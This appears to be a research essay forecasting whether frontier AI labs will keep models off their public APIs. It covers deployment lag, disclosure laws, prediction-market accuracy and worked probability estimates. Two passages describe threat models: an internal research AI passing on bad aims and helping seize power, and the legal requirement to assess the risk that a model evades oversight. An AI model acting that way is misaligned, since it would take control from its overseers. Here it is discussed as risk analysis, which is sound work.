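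The outcome fell between the two predictions. Anthropic began selling Fable 5, but according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the model's classifiers also redirect requests for frontier AI development work to an older model. Such work includes building pretraining pipelines and designing AI chips. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers that might lack adequate safeguards. Customers could therefore buy the model but not get its full help with the kind of work the researchers were asked about. One participant had expected something similar, with labs keeping a large model to themselves and selling cheaper ones trained on its answers.

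### Will the gap widen?

Nardo's post in *Model access for third parties*, written in late June 2026 during the government restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, predicted that public models would probably trail the best internal ones by three to six months. Nardo expected governments to play a larger part in release decisions and to act slowly, and more capable models to need more vetting. Nardo thought labs' desire for revenue would encourage earlier releases, but not enough to offset these delays.

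Nardo also gave roughly a 10% chance that this would be the last generation of models the public could buy. A commenter asked how labs could keep revenue growing exponentially without selling better models. Nardo replied that they might earn more from existing models as use spread, show private demonstrations to investors, or turn to governments for money. Labs have since sold stronger models to the public, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so this did not happen. The argument about slow government has also weakened since June, because federal review has not visibly delayed a launch for long.

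Buck had argued in the spring that competition keeps lags short. OpenAI's post-ChatGPT lead had shrunk so much that the company probably could not hold back a leading model for seven months again. Buck estimated that working inside an AI company was about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This estimate covers everything an employee learns, including safety methods and how colleagues behave, so it is not an estimate of deployment lag. Buck treated Mythos Preview as a partial exception, since Anthropic had published the model's test results within about six weeks of first using it.

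Nardo's and Buck's views are closer than their headline numbers. Buck also thought the gap could grow if one company pulled clearly ahead, for example because its own AI was speeding up its research. A lab with a safe lead would have less reason to sell its best model. The main difference is that a forecaster should watch government involvement on Nardo's view, and the distance between the leading labs on Buck's.

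*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes what might happen if one company were three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In late 2025 the fictional company, OpenBrain, finishes training Agent-1, an internal model that is especially good at AI research. By late 2027, a successor has fully automated that research while the public is still using models that are months behind.

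In a post in early 2026, Eli, one of the scenario's authors, graded its predictions for 2025. Measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and the leading American labs were zero to two months apart, not the predicted three to nine. A reader pointed out that the post didn't grade the prediction of an internal lead, and guessed that customers were getting the best coding agents only about a month after the labs had them. The post's author agreed and apologised for the omission.

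Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview that same February, so the one-month estimate went out of date almost immediately. The 105-day wait for Fable 5 falls within Nardo's range but doesn't confirm the scenario, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the meantime and Anthropic never had a secure lead like OpenBrain's. The most important part of the prediction concerns 2027 and can't be graded yet.

### The case against delaying public release

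*Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 essay on a blog connected with *AI 2027*, disputes the assumption in many safety policies that a lab reduces risk by testing a finished model until it is safe to release. Its concern is that a future AI could seize power for itself or for a small group of people. An earlier AI that was already automating research inside the lab would probably build that AI. If the earlier AI had bad aims, it could pass them on, and by the time anyone considered a public release it would be too late to intervene.

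Delaying the release does nothing about that danger, and the essay argues that it makes things worse in other ways. The public and governments have less time to understand what AI can do. A few people at one company have sole use of the strongest tools, while outside researchers can't study those tools or use them to build defences. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use.

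The strongest objections to public release concern misuse and competition. A public model can help people build weapons or break into computers, and the essay accepts that delay probably reduces this risk in the short term. Rivals can also use a public model for their own research or copy its answers, which the essay calls plausibly the biggest downside. The essay still concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training, on the grounds that the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

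That standard seems too high for a decision about Mythos, since a model can do serious damage without causing a global catastrophe. The argument is more persuasive for a future model that can do most AI research by itself, because the danger would then come mainly from its use inside the lab.

OpenAI came closer to the recommendation with GPT-6 Astra, pausing some internal work as well as slowing the release. If other labs did the same, the usual measure of deployment lag would miss part of the change, because a pause before staff get a model delays public access without widening the gap between staff and public access.

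### What labs have to disclose

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all cover internal use to some extent, but none requires a lab to publish a list of its internal models. Kwon and Casper compared the three laws as they stood in January 2026.

Under California's SB 53, a lab has to publish a transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party. For internal use, large developers must explain in a public safety framework how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define that word. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

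The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same rules. It adds a register that will let officials identify large developers but not the models they run.

The EU position is less clear. The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and the only relevant research exemption is for systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. Using a model to help build commercial products probably falls outside that exemption. But under the code of practice, a company submits a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper think regulators would mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. Under one of the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, some internal use may count as placing a model on the market, but this is untested.

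| Law | Information about internal use | Deadline for serious incidents | What stays hidden from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Public framework; confidential summary every quarter | 15 days | Which models exist, their test results and any release plans |
| RAISE Act | The same, plus a register of developers | 72 hours | The same |
| EU AI Act and code | Safety framework; detailed report if the model counts as marketed | Varies with the incident | Capabilities of models that never reach the market |

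Regulators also have no independent way to check the American summaries. Someone at a lab could report a problem, and SB 53 protects certain employees who do so, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. The confidential summaries are of little use to a forecaster unless an official or a journalist reveals their contents.

Voluntary disclosure has been more informative. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. It also received non-public information about how the companies used these models, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). xAI did not take part.

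METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the evidence in Anthropic's detailed February Risk Report would not by itself have persuaded it that the risk from automated research was very low. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that labs regularly report how their internal models relate to public ones, how they score on a few public benchmarks and how much of the company's internal computing they use. Labs would share the most sensitive details only with regulators or trusted evaluators. They would report benchmark scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner, which would make forecasting questions about internal models much easier to resolve.

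For now, Anthropic's Risk Reports are the best regular source, but they leave long gaps. The company's policy in February required them to cover an internal model only if Anthropic decided that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The report that disclosed Model 2 came out on 14 August but covered the period only to 15 July, as The Next Web noted. The reports appear every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A model that staff start using just after one report's cut-off date may therefore go unreported for four to seven months. A question about internal models should stay open at least that long after the period it covers.

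## How earlier forecasts of model releases did

People have bet on many of the releases described so far, and the prices they paid are public forecasts. Twelve prices from 2026 whose outcomes are now clear were, on average, slightly less accurate than a forecast of 50% every time. They cover only four events, though, and prices from the last month before a deadline were much more accurate than older ones.

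Traders use real money on Polymarket and on Kalshi, a US exchange. A contract on either pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of 20 cents means a probability of about 20%. Manifold's traders use a play currency called mana (Ṁ).

### Government pressure on OpenAI

On 17 June 2026, five days after the directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, traders on Manifold's *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release* saw a 20% chance that US government demands would make OpenAI do so by the end of the year. Only four people had traded, for a total of Ṁ328.

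Nine days later, OpenAI began the GPT-5.6 preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) later described the government's request as a request to delay the rollout. The question's creator had written that a delay at the government's request would count as a yes. The scoring below therefore counts the answer as yes, based on a reading of the rules rather than a recorded settlement.

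The 20% forecast looks low even without hindsight. More than six months remained, the rules were easy to satisfy, and the government had just intervened against OpenAI's main rival.

Another market's price that day was hard to reconcile with it. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* was at 40% with five traders, although it required a legal order and voluntary compliance didn't count. Almost any US order against an OpenAI model would also have counted as a delay or withdrawal in the first question. Both prices could be right only if orders against xAI or from other governments added at least 20 percentage points, which seems implausible. With so few traders, nobody had corrected the mismatch. The GPT-5.6 preview doesn't settle the second question because OpenAI complied with a request, not a legal order.

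### Release dates

Traders were far too confident that the public would get GPT-5.6 in June. Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?* showed a Polymarket price of 92 cents on 18 May, after only $224 of trading. An odds page with the same title gave 93.5% on $97,000 of trading, so the odds were no lower with more trading. That page also labelled the question as settled on 10 June, a month before the public could use the model.

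Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by June 23, 2026?*, which had an earlier deadline, stood at 45 cents on 13 June. Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by July 8, 2026?*, which had a later one, stood at 47 cents on 23 June. The model was released publicly on 9 July, after all three deadlines and one day after the last.

Traders made the opposite mistake about Mythos and underestimated the chance of a release. On 25 April, Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 30, 2026?* (2026) gave a price of 32 cents for a public release, and its *Will Claude 5 be released by June 30, 2026?* gave 17 cents. The Polymarket price for Mythos had dropped to 21% by 2 May. Both contracts stood at 100% after Fable 5 came out on 9 June, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades. The traders could not have known about Fable 5, but they may have relied too much on Anthropic's statement that it did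 not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

The forecasts of when Fable 5 would return after its suspension were better. About two weeks before 1 July, Kalshi traders gave a 57% chance of restored access before that date, 67% before 10 July and 75% before 17 July. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026) showed a 41% chance on 24 June. Access returned on 1 July, narrowly missing Orrery's deadline and Kalshi's first, but meeting Kalshi's later two.

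In September, Kalshi priced the release of OpenAI's next model separately from its name. Hari (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* that on 2 September a contract on Astra's release before 1 October cost 98 to 99 cents, while a contract on a model called GPT-6 or higher cost 87 to 89 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives about an 89% chance that, if OpenAI released the model, it would call it GPT-6 or higher. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

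### Scoring the prices

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The 20% price before OpenAI's delay scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.

The table uses the earliest dated price available for each question. Outcomes are based on the release dates and the rules. A dash means no trading figure is available.

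| Question | Price in 2026 | Trading | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delay or withdrawal under US pressure, Manifold | 20%, 17 June | 4 traders, Ṁ328 | Yes | 0.64 |
| Public Mythos by 30 June, Polymarket | 32%, 25 April | $1,900 in a day | Yes | 0.46 |
| Claude 5 by 30 June, Polymarket | 17%, 25 April | $1,200 in a day | Yes | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.6 by 30 June, Polymarket | 92%, 18 May | $224 | No | 0.85 |
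| GPT-5.6 by 23 June, Polymarket | 45%, 13 June | $6,400 | No | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 by 8 July, Polymarket | 47%, 23 June | $0 | No | 0.22 |
| Fable 5 back before 1 July, Kalshi | 57%, mid-June | – | No | 0.32 |
| Fable 5 back before 10 July, Kalshi | 67%, mid-June | – | Yes | 0.11 |
| Fable 5 back before 17 July, Kalshi | 75%, mid-June | – | Yes | 0.06 |
| Fable 5 back by 30 June, Polymarket | 41%, 24 June | – | No | 0.17 |
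| Astra before 1 October, Kalshi | 98.5%, 2 September | – | Yes | 0.00 |
| GPT-6 before 1 October, Kalshi | 88%, 2 September | – | Yes | 0.01 |

The average for the twelve prices is 0.31. The four from more than a month before the deadline average 0.66, and the eight later ones average 0.14. Some of that difference is normal because more news is available near a deadline. But some of the early prices were too high and others too low, so a forecaster couldn't have fixed them by shifting them all in the same direction.

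These results can't establish whether the traders were well calibrated, meaning that events they priced at 20% happen about 20% of the time. The table has only one price of 20%, and measuring how often such events happen to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 60 independent forecasts at that price. Perfectly calibrated prices like these twelve would score about 0.18 on average, so the actual score of 0.31 would be unusual if the questions were independent. But they aren't, because each depends on the launch of Fable 5, its return, the release of GPT-5.6 or the launch of Astra. One government request to OpenAI accounts for much of the error.

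Three open questions could also change the average. They are the 40% question, Manifold's *Will any OpenAI models be restricted to US in 2026?* (24% on 17 June, with nine traders), and the question on labs cutting API access (9% on 19 April). If all three resolve to no, the average for the fifteen questions falls to 0.26. Manifold's *Will OpenAI broadly release a dedicated Cyber model to Trusted Access users* stood at 68% on 17 June, but it is hard to score because the answer depends on exactly how OpenAI described access by the end of September.

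It is reasonable to give a heavily traded real-money contract substantial weight in its last month, but to move a base rate by only a few percentage points in response to a price set by a handful of people. None of the twelve questions was about whether a model would be missing from the public API after 30 days, so even a good price needs some adjustment before it can be used to forecast that.

### Thin trading and long waits

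The 47% price for GPT-5.6 by 8 July was barely a forecast, because nobody had traded the contract and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was 81 cents. If 47 cents was the midpoint, the offers were at about 6 and 88 cents, which is consistent with almost any opinion about the release. Orrery warns that prices are unreliable when the available offers total less than $1,000, and here they totaled $66.

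Sites can also report different volumes for the same contract. For the Mythos contract ending on 9 June, Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026) gives $791,800 and Struct gives $1.21 million. Much of that trading may have happened after the launch, when traders were only collecting the last fraction of a cent, so a large final volume doesn't mean that earlier prices were based on good information.

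Prices can also be wrong because a question takes a long time to resolve. If the answer is certain to be no, but the question resolves in a year and traders can earn 5% on their money elsewhere, they will pay at most about 95 cents now for a no share that will be worth $1. The prices of yes and no have to add up to $1, so yes stays at about 5 cents although it can't happen. For the same reason, the price of a nearly certain yes stays below its true probability.

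The question on cutting API access probably shows this effect. It was the busiest of the Manifold questions, with 35 traders and Ṁ6,600 of volume. At 9% in April, a correct bet on no would earn about 10% by the end of December, more than eight months later. One Manifold trader called such questions free mana but complained that winning didn't pay much. The 9% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what informed traders believed at the time. The labs have since put their new flagship models on their public APIs, so a no is very likely.

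### Disputes over the rules

A forecaster can predict a release correctly and still lose the bet. In May, Polymarket's rules did not yet include the "Mythos-class" clause. Someone who bet early that month that no model named Mythos would be released to the public by the end of June was right about the name but would have lost because Fable 5 counted.

Kalshi treated the same releases differently. Hari (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, reports that when Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, Kalshi's contract on the next Mythos-class model paid out to yes holders. Its contract on a public release of Mythos did not, even though Fable 5 had been public since June. Averaging Polymarket's and Kalshi's Mythos prices would have combined forecasts for two different questions.

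### Inside information

A lab's employees may know a model's launch date and access terms before anyone else. OpenAI fired an employee who had used its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't disclose the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether they concerned a model. Semafor reported that the company had recently updated its policy to ban such bets explicitly.

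The best evidence about launches comes from Polymarket's public ledger of pseudonymous trades. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts since March 2023, some of them on the release dates of Sora and GPT-5. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 on the correct outcome. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the traders had inside information, and a search that starts from winning bets will also include some that were just lucky.

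Kalshi forbids trading on inside information. Its terms for an AI contract, reproduced in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, bar anyone who holds "material, non-public information" about the outcome. Fortune (2026) reported that, in a case outside AI, Kalshi suspended a video editor for two years and fined him $20,000 for betting on his employer's videos. However, Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that both Kalshi and Polymarket had courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets make prices more accurate.

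US authorities have become stricter about prediction markets. On 12 March 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates Kalshi, issued an advisory on these markets and asked for comments on possible new rules, according to Proskauer. In May, prosecutors charged a Google engineer, who they allege made about $1.2 million on Polymarket using confidential company data (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The data concerned Google's annual list of popular searches, not a model, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). The engineer lives in Switzerland, so working abroad does not protect someone from being charged in the US.

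Insider trading can make a price more accurate in the last day or two, so a sharp move without public news is worth investigating for an outside forecaster, especially if new accounts are behind it. Such a move doesn't show how accurate the price was a month earlier. Most of the suspicious bets were also about when a product would launch, rather than who would be able to use it.

### AI forecasters and human experts

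The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-term questions with clear answers, according to Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 review of the evidence, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. People took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer tournament, a Preseen system was 40th, so a single ranking is weak evidence of skill.

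Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best AI systems score about 31 points and top professionals 36 on a scale that Metaculus uses for both. If the AI systems keep improving at the recent rate of 0.9 points a month, they would catch up around the end of 2026. The estimate assumes that specialised forecasting software helps as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, a figure that was about nine months old.

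AI forecasters suit questions about model releases in some ways, because they can read hundreds of pages in minutes and repeat the work daily, and Astral Codex Ten paid only $8 for one forecast. But the tournaments cover many subjects, so they don't test whether a system can distinguish a partner preview from a public release. The essay also notes that AI experts have sometimes outperformed expert general forecasters on the future of AI. Anyone using an AI forecast here should check which definition of "release" it used.

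FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, has published forecasts about Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the startup that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. By late November 2026, SSI had released no model, product or paper in 29 months. At that point, FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* gave a 3% chance that SSI would release or announce anything by the end of the year. The rule of succession gives almost the same probability for one more month, 1/(29 + 2), or about 3%.

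In August, FutureSearch had put the chance of a release by the end of the year at 38%, after an investor's rumour that SSI would launch a model that month. The rule of succession would have given about 16% for the remaining five months, so FutureSearch's forecast implies a likelihood ratio of about 3 for the rumour and other news. No launch followed. If SSI releases nothing before January, the August forecast will score 0.14 and the November one 0.001, but the later forecast was much easier to make.

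FutureSearch also gave a 40% chance that SSI will show nothing publicly through 2028. It gave a 30% chance that a research publication or demo will come first, and a 24% chance that a hosted model or developer API will. That last category doesn't separate API access from other hosted access, a distinction that matters here. FutureSearch ends by predicting that SSI will build a frontier-class model around June 2030 without having shown the public anything, which is hard to reconcile with its implied 60% chance of something public by the end of 2028.

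## From the evidence to a probability: a worked forecast

The three questions below cover the same 206 days, from 7 December 2026 to 30 June 2027, but the best estimates run from 12% to 98%.

- Wording A: Will OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI release a new named model to outsiders that is not on its public API on the first day?
- Wording B: Will one of them release such a model that is still not on the public API 30 days later?
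- Wording C: On 30 June, will the strongest model that OpenAI has announced have no public API access?

A and B use the definitions recommended earlier, so a restricted version with its own name counts as a model even if a public version shares its weights. In C, "announced" means announced for customers, because labs also publish results from research models they don't plan to sell. "Strongest" means the general-purpose model that the lab calls its most capable.

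### The base rate, by lab and kind of release

For A and B, the best reference class is May to October 2026, when restricted releases had become routine. The earlier count includes eight launches from those months in which a model was missing from the public API on day one. GPT-6 Astra is the ninth, because OpenAI gave it to selected organisations first. CloudZero, a company that tracks cloud costs, notes that OpenAI published the model's prices before it was generally available through the API. A gap of a few days is enough for A but does not affect B.

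| Lab | Restricted versions, still off the API after 30 days | Flagship previews that reached the API sooner | App-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

November added two more restricted versions, GPT-6 Cyber and Claude Mythos 5.2. Neither can resolve the questions, because both came out before 7 December.

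At one case a month, the constant-rate formula gives B a 99.9% chance over the 6.8 months. That treats the rate as known, and six cases are too few to know it. A better formula averages over all the rates that could have produced k cases in m months. If no order of magnitude for the rate was favoured beforehand, the probability of at least one case in the next r months is

1 − (m / (m + r))^k

For B, this is 1 − (6/12.8)⁶, or 98.9%. For A, with nine cases, it is 99.9%.

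Applied to each lab's own cases, the formula gives OpenAI a 90% chance of a B release, Anthropic 78% and Google 53%. The chance that at least one lab has such a release is one minus the chance that none does:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) = 1 − (0.10 × 0.22 × 0.47) = 99%

The 0% estimates for Meta and xAI can't be right, but correcting them would hardly change the combined probability, because the other three labs already bring it to 99%. Anthropic's 78% is also too low. Its Mythos updates came 84 and 69 days apart. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) is dated 9 November, so the same gaps would put the next update between 17 January and 1 February. Two or three updates could come before July.

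Anthropic also still has its reasons for restricting Mythos. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that experts without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce submissions made with Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for those made with the less capable Opus 5.5 (system card, quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

### The latest statements about held-back models

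*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) is the most recent account of models held back at the two companies. More than two dozen sources described internal debates and said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

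The companies' official statements were milder. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

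Neither company named a model that it would offer only to selected customers. If the advocates of internal use won the argument, A and B would become less likely, because both require an outside customer. Mills also describes a compromise in which labs build products for science, mathematics or office work on a model without giving customers the model itself. A model with no name of its own in those products wouldn't count either. Labs could therefore withhold much more than they do now while the number of qualifying cases fell.

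General warnings of a slowdown have also been a poor guide to access. On 20 August, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that OpenAI was slowing both the development and the release of new models, but OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 14 days later. Its list of releases then shows GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. GPT-6.1 Sol came out one day after the news that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

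Labs disclose more about what their unreleased models can do than about who will get access to them. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a research version of Claude that had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques involved to lead to a proof, but Mills reported that by late November an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the hypothesis.

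According to FutureSearch, OpenAI has described its models trained since 28 August as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra. One of them scored 0.875 on BenchCAD 2.0, an engineering benchmark, compared with 0.594 for GPT-6 Astra. FutureSearch was writing before GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, and that launch may have reduced the backlog of unreleased models.

The November launches are stronger evidence about access than any of these statements. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the API and OpenAI's own products on the same day, with API prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, as Rojas reported. GPT-6 Astra had cost $10 and $50. The new prices match those Anthropic set for Fable 5.2 eight days earlier, which suggests the two companies are competing for API customers with their best public models.

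The estimates for Google, Meta and xAI below rest on their release records, not on statements about models they are holding back.

### General-purpose models with no public version

B is very likely, mainly because labs keep updating restricted cybersecurity and biology models. A narrower version of B counts only general-purpose models that still have no version on the public API after 30 days. Four models met this definition in the 22 months to October: Grok 3, Grok 4.1, Mythos Preview and Muse Spark. The formula gives a probability of 1 − (22/28.8)⁴, or 66%, for this version.

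Two of the four cases would be hard to repeat. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before it had the safeguards it now uses for Fable, and Meta released Muse Spark before it had opened an API. If we count only the two Grok models, the formula gives 42%. Mills's report has a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.2, since a lab worried about a model might offer it to partners or to nobody. That raises the probability to 46%.

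The table estimates each lab separately to show what happens when they all respond to the same pressure. "Strict" means the US government regularly asks labs to limit new flagship models to selected partners for more than a month. "Relaxed" means reviews stay as invisible as they have been since July. The percentages for the labs are judgements, and the average weights the strict scenario at 20%.

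| Lab | Strict review | Relaxed review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 8% | 16% |
| Google | 40% | 5% | 12% |
| xAI | 30% | 12% | 16% |
| Meta | 30% | 6% | 11% |
| At least one lab | 93% | 31% | – |

The 20% weight starts from the earlier estimate of a 4% to 7% chance, over three months, of a government restriction lasting more than 30 days. Over this longer period, the chance rises to 9% to 15%. The weight is slightly higher than that range because reviews could be strict without keeping any model off the API for that long. xAI has the highest figure under relaxed review because it has repeatedly launched Grok models in its app first.

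Multiplying the averages as if the labs were independent gives

1 − (0.86 × 0.84 × 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.89) = 52%

This is too high. The multiplication treats the absence of a case at Anthropic as irrelevant to OpenAI. In fact, if Anthropic has no case, review is probably relaxed, and OpenAI is then less likely to have one too. The chance that all five labs have no case is therefore greater than the product. To correct for this, combine the labs within each scenario and average only at the end:

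(0.20 × 93%) + (0.80 × 31%) = 44%

The correction assumes that the labs move together. Competition could partly offset it, because a lab can win customers by offering its model through the public API when a rival has restricted one. OpenAI's same-day API launch of GPT-6.2 Astra fits that pattern, although Anthropic had restricted only Mythos, not Fable. If labs mostly did the opposite of each other, multiplying the averages would give too low a figure.

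The result depends more on the weight given to strict review than on any one lab's figures. A weight of 10% gives a probability of 37%, and a weight of 40% gives 56%. The best estimate for this narrower version of B is about 45%, close to the result from past cases. This agreement is only modest support, because both calculations used the same releases.

### Allowing for a change in how labs restrict models

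Government review has little effect on the main version of B, because labs would probably keep selling restricted versions in either scenario. The bigger risk is that labs stop giving those versions separate names and instead unlock extra abilities for vetted customers, as Anthropic already does with Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do so early in the period, and that B would then have a 75% chance, mostly from specialised models such as OpenAI's Rosalind line. The same method gives B a probability of (0.10 × 75%) + (0.90 × 98.9%), or 97%. If the chance that all three do so is 25% instead, the probability of B falls to 93%.

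A is less sensitive to this because a short preview is enough. Even if only the three flagship previews since May counted, the formula would give A a probability of 90%. The final estimate of 98% allows for a change in practice and for disputes about what counts as the first day.

### Where a named lab will stand on 30 June

Wording C is about the situation on one date, so the forecast should start from the share of days on which the lab's strongest announced model was missing from the public API, not from a count of launches. The table covers the 214 days from 1 May to 30 November 2026.

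| Lab | Share of days missing | Forecast for 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 8% | 12% |
| Anthropic, if Fable and Mythos are two models | 100% | 90% |
| Anthropic, if they are one model | 27% | 10% |
| Google | About 7% | 8% |
| Meta | 32% | 6% |
| xAI | None known | 6% |

OpenAI's 8% comes from the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 Sol and the few days before GPT-6 Astra reached ordinary developers, counting from the day an outside customer first got access to each model. Counting Astra from OpenAI's first public warning about it on 7 August would raise the share to about 20%, even though nobody outside OpenAI could buy the model yet.

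OpenAI's release schedule and a small chance of a longer restriction together raise the estimate from 8% to 12%. OpenAI released its last three flagships 69 and 75 days apart. At the average gap of 72 days, the third flagship after GPT-6.2 Astra would be due on 21 June, and a two-week preview starting then would make C resolve yes. The increase is small because a schedule projected that far ahead is unreliable and GPT-6.2 Astra had no preview.

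For Anthropic, the forecast depends almost entirely on whether Mythos and Fable count as separate models. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it said it aimed to widen access. Since then it has let more organisations apply, but ordinary developers still can't call any Mythos model.

The one-model estimate is well below 27% because 39 of Anthropic's 58 missing days came before it released Fable 5, and the other 19 resulted from the government's directive. All of Meta's missing days came before it opened its API.

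### The forecasts, and what should change them

| Question | Best estimate | Reasonable range | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: not on the API on day one | 98% | 95–99% | Restricted versions count as new models |
| B: still not on it after 30 days | 97% | 93–99% | Labs keep giving those versions their own names |
| B, general-purpose models only | 45% | 35–55% | The chance of strict government review |
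| C: OpenAI | 12% | 7–20% | "Announced" excludes models that no customer can use |
| C: Anthropic, two models | 90% | 80–95% | Mythos counts separately from Fable |

Several dates should prompt a new forecast:

- **16 December to 19 January.** OpenAI's next Cyber model is due if it follows GPT-6.2 Astra by the same 29 to 63 days as its predecessors. Its release would settle A as soon as it appeared and B 30 days later.
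- **17 January to 1 February.** The next Mythos update is due. If Anthropic instead launched one top model with extra abilities for vetted customers, the chance of a general move away from separate names might rise from 10% to 40%. B would then fall to 89%.
- **By mid-February.** Anthropic's next Risk Report should appear, if it keeps to its interval of three to six months. News of another internal model should barely change A or B.
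- **31 May.** A model released after this date can't complete its 30 days by 30 June. B therefore has to stay open until 30 July.

Some of the most important news has no scheduled date. If a lab announced a partner preview of a flagship without promising general availability within weeks, and attributed this to the government, strict review might warrant a weight of 50%. The probability of the narrower version of B would then rise to 62%, even before counting the preview itself. A preview with a promised date for general availability should raise the probability much less, since most of the flagships that labs gave to selected organisations first in 2026 reached the public API within 30 days.

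A market price could also be useful, but only if the market's rules match the question and people are actively trading it.

### Updating as the deadline approaches

If weeks pass without a case, the forecast should fall for two reasons. Less time remains, and the quiet period suggests that cases are rarer than the forecaster thought. After s months without one, the earlier formula becomes

1 − ((m + s) / (m + s + r))^k

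Here r is the number of months remaining. The table applies it to B without the allowance for a change in naming.

| Date, with no qualifying launch so far | Months left | Rate fixed at one a month | Rate updated for the quiet period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December | 6.8 | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 7 February | 4.7 | 99% | 94% |
| 7 April | 2.8 | 94% | 77% |
| 7 June | 0.8 | 55% | 32% |

The probability barely changes for two months and then falls quickly. By April, a forecaster who updated only for the time remaining would overestimate it by 17 percentage points.

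The forecast for the narrower version of B falls sooner because it starts lower. Suppose that no qualifying launch has happened by 20 March, halfway through the period, and that launches are equally likely at any time within each scenario. The chance of no such launch by then is 27% under strict review and 83% under relaxed review. By Bayes' rule, the probability of strict review falls from 20% to 8%, and the chance of a qualifying launch in the second half is 21%, less than half the original forecast.

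If a lab gave partners a preview of a flagship model on 10 March, a forecaster on 20 March should estimate how likely the model is to stay off the public API for 20 more days, rather than count the period as quiet.

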